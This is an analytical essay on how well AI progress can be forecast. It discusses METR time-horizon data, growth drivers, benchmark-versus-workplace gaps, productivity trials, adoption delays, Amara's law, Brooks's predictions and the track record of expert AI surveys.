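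A single new model can strongly sway opinion, as GPT-5 did in August 2025. One reply in tdo's thread called its 25-minute time horizon at 80% success strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in the AI 2027 scenario, which had the horizon reaching four hours by the end of the year. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, and judged progress somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps. The reply may have been right to doubt the AI 2027 curve, but the growth rate had already risen. A later Epoch AI analysis dates a 40% acceleration in the time horizon to October 2024.

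A sudden jump raises the same difficulty in reverse. After Anthropic's Mythos model scored unusually well on the Epoch index, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations:

- **Noise or catching up:** one result barely changes the trend, and Anthropic had been behind on this index.
- **A one-off increase in computing power:** Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. Such a leap brings future progress forward and can't continue at the same rate.
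- **General skills:** models may be learning to handle long tasks in general, in which case progress on such tasks would keep accelerating.
- **Feedback:** AI may be making researchers so productive that they build better AI sooner.

The first two explanations point to a return to the old growth rate, and the last two point to a new one. Todd did not think feedback explained the jump. The score alone could not distinguish between the four explanations.

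Cotra gives a reason to think that an AI system's time horizon could in practice become infinite. Few tasks take a year in the way that fixing a single bug takes an hour, because most large software projects break down into pieces that different people can do in parallel. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might make steady progress on projects of any size, and the time horizon would no longer have a meaningful upper limit. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task. But if it works even partly, a steep rise in already long time horizons would reflect how people organise big projects as well as how capable the models are.

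### What the measurements can support

METR also has the least data on long tasks. Its January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR put at more than eight hours. With so few tasks left that the model couldn't do, METR could barely set an upper limit on its ability, which is why its interval was so wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the November rate. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

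METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans have opposing biases. METR averages only successful attempts, and the people who would have needed longest are more likely to give up, so tasks look shorter than they are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this pushes the estimates towards a lower bound. But METR hires people who are new to each project, and it thinks an expert who already knew the code would usually be faster.

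*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in those task times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

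This combination makes sense on a logarithmic axis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every time horizon doubles, and the line moves up without getting steeper. The error then changes forecasts of when the time horizon will reach a given length, but not forecasts of how fast it will grow. At the November rate, a 2.3-fold error shifts such a date by a little over four months.

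The growth rate could still be off by more than 10%, even though the doubling time stayed stable in this check. ErnestScribbler varied the human times but kept the same tasks, and the doubling time had moved by 20% when METR changed its tasks. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would also change the slope. For example, METR may have hired stronger people for harder tasks. The long tasks would then look too short, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this and asked METR for it.

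Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of the same 228 tasks found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This challenges the use of human time as a unit more than it challenges the trend. They also estimated each system's general ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to METR's published time horizons. So METR's chart seems to track ability well overall, even though some of the lengths in minutes are misleading, especially for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

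The reanalysis found another reason for wide intervals, which is that a model's attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Running a model six times on one task therefore gives much less information than running it once on six tasks, so METR can't make up for a shortage of long tasks by repeating the ones it has. Nguyen and Fithian add that there is no reason to assume longer tasks will follow the roughly straight relationship found so far. Another flat stretch could make steady progress look sudden, and a steep one could make it look stalled.

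### Hidden drivers

Moore could foresee a slowdown because he knew what was producing the growth. AI's growth comes mainly from more computing power and from better algorithms, which make better use of that power. Computing power and the time horizon both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, so it is hard to separate the effect of computing power from that of algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that computing power may not keep growing at that rate until 2030. In their model, spending on computing also speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, because researchers need computers to run experiments, so a slowdown in computing would hold back both sources of progress.

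Outsiders estimate the contribution of algorithms by asking how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same ability. Their estimates vary widely. Epoch AI puts the reduction at about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of threefold, based on models from 2012 to 2023, and calculates 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025. These estimates don't measure quite the same thing, because MIRI's figure follows the cheapest models to reach a level of ability, often one that more expensive models had already reached, and includes improvements made after the initial training. Over two years, the lowest rate would produce a 9-fold reduction and the highest a 3,600-fold reduction.

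Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates of its training runs have typically been too high. This would distort forecasts based on those estimates. Suppose a new model improves on its predecessor as much as if it had used 24 times the computing power. An outsider who thinks it used four times as much will credit algorithms with a sixfold gain. If it actually used only twice as much, the gain from algorithms was twelvefold.

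If better algorithms account for most of AI's progress, that progress could continue for some time with little growth in computing power. Forecasters who expect AI to slow down when computing power becomes scarce could then be wrong. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the argument by Whitfill and colleagues that better algorithms depend on it.

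Even a good measure may not reflect a change in the source of progress. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan explains that it doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well. Epoch's break between ordinary and reasoning models came as developers were putting much more into the second stage. Such a shift can also produce a temporary burst of growth. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can quickly increase that share tenfold, and then tenfold again, but after that the amount can grow only as fast as its total computing power.

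AI's own contribution to research could have a more lasting effect. METR examined this at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the conclusion that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's work on AI research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. A year's progress at the old rate takes about nine months at the low end of the interval and four months at the high end.

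A doubled rate doesn't mean that growth will keep accelerating. If AI makes researchers twice as productive and that gain then stops growing, the trend gets steeper only once. For the doubling time to keep shrinking, each improvement in AI has to speed up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next one. In chips, the difficulty grew so fast that an 18-fold increase in researchers only kept the pace steady. By Mowshowitz's account, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. This differs from the experience with chips, but it covers a short period at one company.

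Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their computing power. With a few years of such figures, forecasters could ask which source of AI's growth is about to run out, as Moore did for chips in 1975.

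Companies may also change the trend on purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measures, and not cross each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan supports shared measures for this purpose but lists drawbacks of relying on loss. The chip industry's roadmap helped keep Moore's law going, whereas this agreement would use a shared forecast to hold back progress. A curve fitted to past results can't predict whether companies will sign such an agreement or keep to it.

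## From measured ability to effects in the world

A forecast of AI's test scores is only the first step in predicting its effects on jobs or economic growth. To predict how much AI will raise a country's output, a forecaster also has to estimate how well the scores carry over to real work, how much of that work people will hand to AI, and how much more they will produce as a result.

These later steps can add more uncertainty than the trend itself. A hypothetical forecaster might have 95% ranges that extend above and below the central estimate by a factor of 2 for test scores, 5 for the step from scores to work, 3 for adoption and 2 for the gain from each use. If the effect is the product of all four and the errors are independent, the combined range extends by a factor of about 9 each way. Knowing the future test scores exactly would narrow that only to about 8.

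### Test scores and work inside AI companies

METR warned at the start of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance was unclear. Benchmarks tend to use tasks whose results a program can check. Training does too, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction (Newsroom America). A rising score may therefore overstate progress on other kinds of work.

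In November 2026, Naam tried to measure the difference. He converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, then compared them with horizons for the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give their own AI systems. All the horizons are for an 80% success rate.

| Estimate of AI's time horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's in-house horizon | Multiple of Google's in-house horizon |
|---|---|---|
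| From index scores, for matching models | 33 | 41 |
| From the AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| From index scores, for the frontier on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The last estimate is 26.7 hours, so the in-house horizons behind those two ratios are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The first row is the fairest comparison because it matches the models.

Naam's OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how its researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports some of the results. In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by the kind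 of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

These rates are far below what benchmarks suggest. In July, *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) reported that AI systems had completed week-long programming tasks on MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, although they could not solve the hardest ones. An earlier OpenAI report, from September, found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs help can still be useful, but it doesn't free its user to do something else for the whole day.

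Part of the difference between measured ability and effects in the world comes from how much reliability the work demands. Epoch AI calculates that a model with a time horizon of an hour at 50% success has a horizon of less than a minute at 99%, if the same curve holds that far. A forecaster who applies the one-hour figure to work that has to be right almost every time will expect far too much of the model.

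Naam lists three objections to the comparison: the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, some in-house tasks may be impossible, and Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies.

The objection about the index has some merit, because equal steps on such an index need not be equal gains in ability, and converting it into hours therefore requires assumptions. But the conversion would have to be off by about five doublings to explain the whole 33-fold gap.

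Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap. METR counts only successful human attempts when it times a task, so somebody has finished nearly every task it has timed. Researchers at a company may ask for things that nobody could do, such as making a bad idea work. If 15% of the tasks at every length were impossible, GPT-5 would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, that would cut its 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5, which would account for a factor of more than five and leave a factor of about six unexplained. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a model that completed every possible task would have no 80% horizon.

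The evidence about Anthropic is harder to weigh. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed rests largely on evidence that the company redacted. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of it. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's figures should also make people doubt METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so a large speed-up at one company should be visible at the other. OpenAI's researchers use far more AI than they did in July, but experiments per researcher have almost levelled off.

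Forecasters also need to know whether the gap is growing. If it stays at 33-fold, and METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months holds, real work follows the benchmark trend about 18 months later. Todd notes that in METR's original study, AI did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, which suggests a steady delay. But Naam finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

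OpenAI's success rates give some support to both views. METR's kind of curve, drawn through the two task lengths, gives these in-house horizons:

| Success rate required | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

This is a crude calculation from four numbers, and OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. But it suggests that the 50% horizon doubled in about five months while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Impossible or badly described tasks could contribute to this pattern, because a model will fail them however capable it is. The benchmark trend may therefore be a fair guide to work that people can easily check and repeat, but a poor guide to work that needs to be right the first time.

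### A trial with experienced programmers

Success rates don't show whether AI saves time, because a person might have finished the same work faster without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this for METR with a randomised trial. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on mature software projects, on which they had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude models.

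Before the trial, the developers and two groups of experts forecast how AI would change the time per task. The table also includes METR's later results.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% | |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% | |
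| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured from August 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured from August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

All three groups expected AI to save time, but tasks took longer with it. Even after doing the work, the developers thought AI had made them faster. This is a reason to be careful with surveys such as OpenAI's, in which the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. The answer shows how much researchers value the agents, but it doesn't measure how much faster the agents make them.

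In early 2025, METR measured the time horizons of leading models at between one and two hours. A model could pass many hour-long tests and still slow down the 16 expert developers in the study, probably because they knew their projects unusually well. METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take people who are new to a project, and those people have more to gain from help. The study's result therefore can't show how AI affects a beginner or someone starting a new program.

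The measured slowdown was soon no longer a reliable predictor of AI's effect, even on similar developers. METR (2026) described a second trial, which covered more than 800 tasks and included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results leaned towards a speed-up, but neither group's interval excluded a small slowdown. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but calls these data only very weak evidence of how much more.

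The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Holding back a few tasks from a trial can hide most of an AI tool's benefit. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. If AI shortens six of them by 5% and the other four by 90%, the total falls from 100 hours to 61. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will measure a saving of 5% instead of 39%. People who have come to depend on a tool may hold back the tasks it helps with most, which can make its measured effect look small.

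METR also found that some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count, and that some left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI. It now plans to try shorter, more intensive experiments and to give developers fixed tasks. The shorter experiments could reduce the selection problem, but fixed tasks would lose an advantage of the original trial, in which developers chose work they needed to do anyway.

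### From useful tools to widespread use

A tool that saves time in a trial has no wider effect until people build products around it and change how they work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these steps take decades. They distinguish better AI methods, such as a new language model, from applications that use those methods and from the spread of those applications through society. Methods can improve suddenly, but other factors limit how fast people can build and adopt applications.

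Safety concerns are one limit on how quickly new methods are put to use. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. Organisations have reason to be cautious, because complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the infection.

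Habits and organisations also limit a technology's effects. Electric motors brought factories little benefit at first, because owners kept the old layout. The large gains came after they redesigned buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and a clear effect on productivity statistics. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so AI developers may have to learn it one industry, or even one firm, at a time.

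Counting users can hide this delay. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor give the resulting rise in labour productivity as 0.125% to 0.875%. Dividing one by the other implies a gain of 25% in the hours when people used AI:

rise in productivity = share of hours with AI × gain in those hours

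If the gain stays at 25%, using AI in a fifth of all working hours would raise productivity by 5%. That would add about half a percentage point to annual growth if it happened over ten years, or about 2.5 points if it happened over two. A forecaster who correctly predicted the tool and the number of users could therefore still get annual growth wrong by a factor of five by misjudging how quickly adoption happens.

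Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise forecasting questions that use exams as a proxy for broader abilities. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam answers in mathematics, physics and computer science. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but that shows little about whether it can handle a client's case. Such questions are easy to score, so a forecaster can build a good record on them without learning to predict effects on society.

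One reply to the argument is that AI should spread faster than electricity because people already own the computers and phones it requires. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that being able to use a tool is different from using it well, and that people need time to change their routines. This answer is good for hospitals and large firms but weaker for individual programmers. Within about a year, developers went from accepting a trial that barred AI on half their tasks to turning one down. METR also reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Code had written about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing software.

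Another reply is that AI could have a large effect without spreading through the economy. Companies that build AI can use it in their own research without having to persuade a hospital or regulator. Before June 2026, coding agents at OpenAI ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. OpenAI reports that by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Running time doesn't measure how much useful work the agents did, but the increase shows that OpenAI adopted them very quickly.

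Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they expect benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment. They are probably right that hospitals won't quickly reorganise around a better model. The argument is less convincing for effects that a few companies could produce by themselves, such as faster AI research. A single forecast of "AI's impact" would combine these fast and slow effects and would probably be wrong about both.

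### Revenue, productivity and growth in 2026

By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic reached about $100 billion a year in combined revenue by July 2026, which was faster than most forecasters had expected. This shows that customers are willing to pay for AI. But the revenue is equal to only about 0.3% of the US economy, and a company can pay for software for years before it works out how to use it well.

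Productivity figures show no comparable jump. In November, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year, at the low end of the range for the previous two years. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument predicts this delay. But the figures could look the same if a fast expansion had only recently begun, because ordinary year-to-year variation can easily hide an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point.

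Growth in total output is even harder to interpret. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and Axios attributed an upward revision to consumer spending and AI-driven investment. A new data centre adds to output when a company builds it, whether or not anyone later works faster because of it. That part of growth reflects what investors expect AI to do. If they are wrong, investment could fall even if AI's abilities don't change.

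### Amara's law

Many people summarise this kind of delay with Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. It is an adage rather than a tested law, and it doesn't specify how long the short run or the long run is, so people can make almost any technology fit it by choosing the dates afterwards.

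Slow adoption can produce the pattern, but only if people make a particular mistake. In the table, a technology's use follows an S-curve from 2% of households to 50% after 20 years. Three forecasters predict its use at the start. The first knows when it will reach half of households but expects it to rise at a steady pace until then. The other two see only the first year's growth. One assumes use will keep rising by the same number of percentage points each year, and the other assumes it will keep growing at the same percentage rate.

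| Years from the start | Actual use | Steady progress to 50% | Same rise in points each year | Same growth rate each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5% | 26% | 6% | 13% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 74% | 15% | over 100% |

Amara's law is not a general consequence of S-curves, because only the forecaster who expects steady progress makes the errors that Amara described. The forecaster who adds the same number of points predicts too little throughout, as people did in the experiments on exponential growth. Extending the growth rate gives a forecast that is nearly right after ten years and far too high after twenty.

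The historical evidence is also mixed. Electrification fits the second half of Amara's saying, at least for anyone who judged electric motors by their first decades in factories. Whatley and Agar's examples of promises that came too early fit the first half. But energy modellers underestimated how far solar costs would fall within ten years, and forecasters of nuclear power costs were too optimistic for several decades. Both errors are the opposite of what the saying would lead us to expect. They don't test it directly, though, because the forecasts were about costs and Amara was talking about effects. Recent underestimates of AI test scores don't refute the saying either, because test scores aren't effects.

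People also tend to illustrate Amara's law with technologies that eventually succeeded. Nobody can underestimate the long-run effects of a technology that never had any, so leaving out the failures makes the law's second half, that we underestimate long-run effects, look more reliable than it is. A fair test would need a list of technologies chosen in advance, with dated forecasts of their effects and an agreed measure for each. Without such a test, the law is a useful reminder that effects can arrive late, but it doesn't justify lowering every short-range forecast and raising every long-range one.

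### Brooks's dated predictions

Dated predictions by one person avoid some of these problems. On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, with dates running to 2050. He has reviewed them every January since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) explains that he was responding to hype, including fears that truck drivers would soon lose their jobs.

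*Rodney Brooks Prediction Scorecard for 2023* (2023) describes the three labels Brooks used for when an event will happen: "by" a given year, "no earlier than" a given year, and "not in my lifetime", which means after 1 January 2050. These labels make the predictions easy to check, but they don't give probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell how sure he was. A "no earlier than" prediction also counts as correct if the event never happens. Someone could therefore keep an excellent record for most of this century by predicting "no earlier than 2100" for everything, while telling people very little about when to expect anything.

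Driverless cars show why Brooks expected delays. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast them with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but their developers have needed more than two decades because they can't let cars crash thousands of times on public roads to learn from their mistakes. A forecaster who used progress in games to predict progress in driving would have expected driverless cars much too early.

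A setback can also easily look final. Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) said that sceptics had felt vindicated when authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets for blocking traffic and emergency vehicles and injuring bystanders. In California, the order applied only to Cruise, and its rival Waymo kept operating. Brooks's new predictions for the ten years to 2036, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (2026), name Waymo and Zoox as the companies that will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States.

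Brooks expects the key measure to be how often people have to intervene. OpenAI's unaided success rates reflect the same distinction, since they exclude tasks that agents completed with help. A driverless taxi looks fully automated to its passenger, but its effect on costs and jobs depends on how many cars one remote worker can look after. A company whose workers can each handle three cars still needs a large staff, a hundred times what it would need if each could handle three hundred.

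Brooks has been less accurate about AI software. In January 2024 he warned that another "AI winter", a collapse in interest and funding, might be just around the corner, but nearly three years later, revenue and investment have grown enormously. To his credit, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes sections on what he nearly got wrong and on surprises he missed in 2018. His doubts were sound for self-driving cars but a poor guide to language models, which companies can release without first proving that they are safe on public roads.

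### How unused ability delays effects and then releases them

A capability overhang can lead forecasters to either overestimate or underestimate a technology's effects. Suppose the time that AI could save an office worker doubles every year, but for three years workers save only 5% of that time. Then better tools and new habits raise the share to 40%.

| Year | Hours AI could save each week | Share of the saving in use | Hours saved each week |
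|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 5% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 40% | 6.4 |

In year 3, a forecast based on ability alone would give a saving of eight hours, twenty times the actual figure. Extending the last column to year 4 would give 0.8 hours, an eighth of the actual saving. The technology's ability doubled in year 4, as it had every year, but the saving grew sixteen-fold because people began to use ability that was already there.

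LatestLY reports that OpenAI called the overhang "immense" in November 2025. OpenAI has a reason to say this because it sells AI, but the idea is still plausible. Electrification shows that owners can leave most of a technology's benefits unused for decades until somebody finds a better way to organise the work.

Use of AI inside OpenAI has risen in jumps. Willison (2026) describes a chart of the median researcher's daily spending on agents. It was about $50 in April and $150 in June, stayed there into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. By October, according to EconoTimes, it was $2,400. These figures are based on list prices, and OpenAI says that part of the later increase may reflect a shift to more expensive models.

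A jump in use doesn't prove that an overhang existed. Willison's best guess is that the rise in late July began when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. In that case, people were responding to new ability, and outsiders who knew only the public models could not have predicted the timing. The clearest evidence of an overhang would be a large rise in use, or in results, while the model stayed the same. For instance, a company could give two groups the same old model, one with its original tools and the other with the latest ones, and compare how much work each completed.

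More use may also have a limited effect because other parts of the work become bottlenecks. Suppose writing code takes up half of a researcher's time and agents make it eight times faster. Research as a whole then becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would only be twice as fast unless the other half of the work also sped up. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and computing power to become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear. If AI later learns to do those remaining tasks, the earlier gains in coding will suddenly have a much larger effect on the speed of research.

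## How forecasts of AI have fared

People have published dated forecasts of AI since the 1950s. Those that expected human-level AI by 1990 were wrong, but it is too early to judge one that expects it in 2055, however late that now looks. Most of the forecasts that can be scored are about narrower achievements, such as winning at chess, passing a benchmark or proving a theorem. Early forecasts often expected these too soon, and recent ones have mostly expected them too late.

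### Early optimism

For the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, Muehlhauser (2016) read histories of AI and tracked down the original forecasts to find out whether the field deserved its reputation for hype. He concluded that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for a computer to beat the champion. In 1970 the mathematician I. J. Good expected a machine far cleverer than any person by about 1994, give or take ten years. No such machine existed by 2004, so his estimate was too early and his range too narrow.

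Some of the optimism came from a belief that chess required the core of human intelligence, and that a program able to master it would be close to mastering everything else. Chess programs improved but didn't gain broader abilities.

Muehlhauser also found that later writers exaggerated the hype. A much-cited 1970 magazine article quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying this, and the article contains other plain errors. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of opinion at the time. In it, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. More than half were therefore too optimistic, but a large minority were not. After about 1973, few experts expected human-level AI in the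 medium term.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups, including leading AI researchers, by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that human-level AI existed. The median answers in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The averages were 2036, 2081 and 2183, because some people gave extremely late dates. The date for a 50% chance is therefore 41 years later if the answers are summarised by the average instead of the median. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes a similar difficulty with later surveys, where analysts have to use judgement both to fit a probability curve to each person's few answers and to combine the curves.

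The wording of the question matters even more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023 of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Some researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated the same for every occupation. The table gives the year by which the combined answers reached a 50% chance.

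| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations are made up of tasks, so the forecast dates for AI being able to do every task and every occupation should be close, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. People answering about occupations had first considered several particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have brought obstacles to mind. The 2023 forecasts also depended on whether researchers named a year for a given probability or a probability for a given year. For the question about tasks, their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years when they named a year and within 34 years when they named a probability.

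Answers that change this much probably don't come from settled beliefs. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues looked for this bias and found little. It would also tend to make respondents predict progress that is too fast, but the clearest errors in these surveys have been predictions that were too slow.

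The surveys also included shorter-range milestones, which are easier to score. The writer Scott Alexander checked 32 of them in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. The 2016 forecasts looked excellent. Six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six later, and only one outcome fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human Angry Birds players by then, and it had not. They had also expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021.

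The 2022 forecasts looked very inaccurate. Nine milestones had already happened, all before their median forecast dates, and the researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Five arrived with ChatGPT, three months after the survey closed, though the median forecasts had put them four to ten years away. Some of the others had happened before the survey began. For example, an AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers forecast that milestone for 2027.

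Alexander suggests that people have a sense of how many years away a difficult achievement ought to sound, and give a similar number whenever someone asks. If they always gave the same number, their predicted dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys. The median shift was three years, halfway between that and keeping their original dates. This habit did little harm in 2016, but it led to large errors once the achievements were only months away.

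However, the 2022 score was bound to look one-sided. The earliest median date for any milestone was 2024, so by 2023 milestones could have come early but not late. The five ChatGPT milestones are also closer to one surprise than to five. The good score for 2016 covered only the milestones that had come due, which left out longer-range forecasts such as the same researchers' date of 2066 for AI's first proof of a theorem worthy of a top mathematics journal.

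### The thirty-year forecast that took two years

The largest forecasting error so far has been in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

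On 8 September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes how 10,000 AI agents, directed by mathematicians, showed that the Navier-Stokes equations for the flow of fluids can break down. A computer proof checker confirmed the argument. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reports that in November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems, in 17 million lines of computer-checked code.

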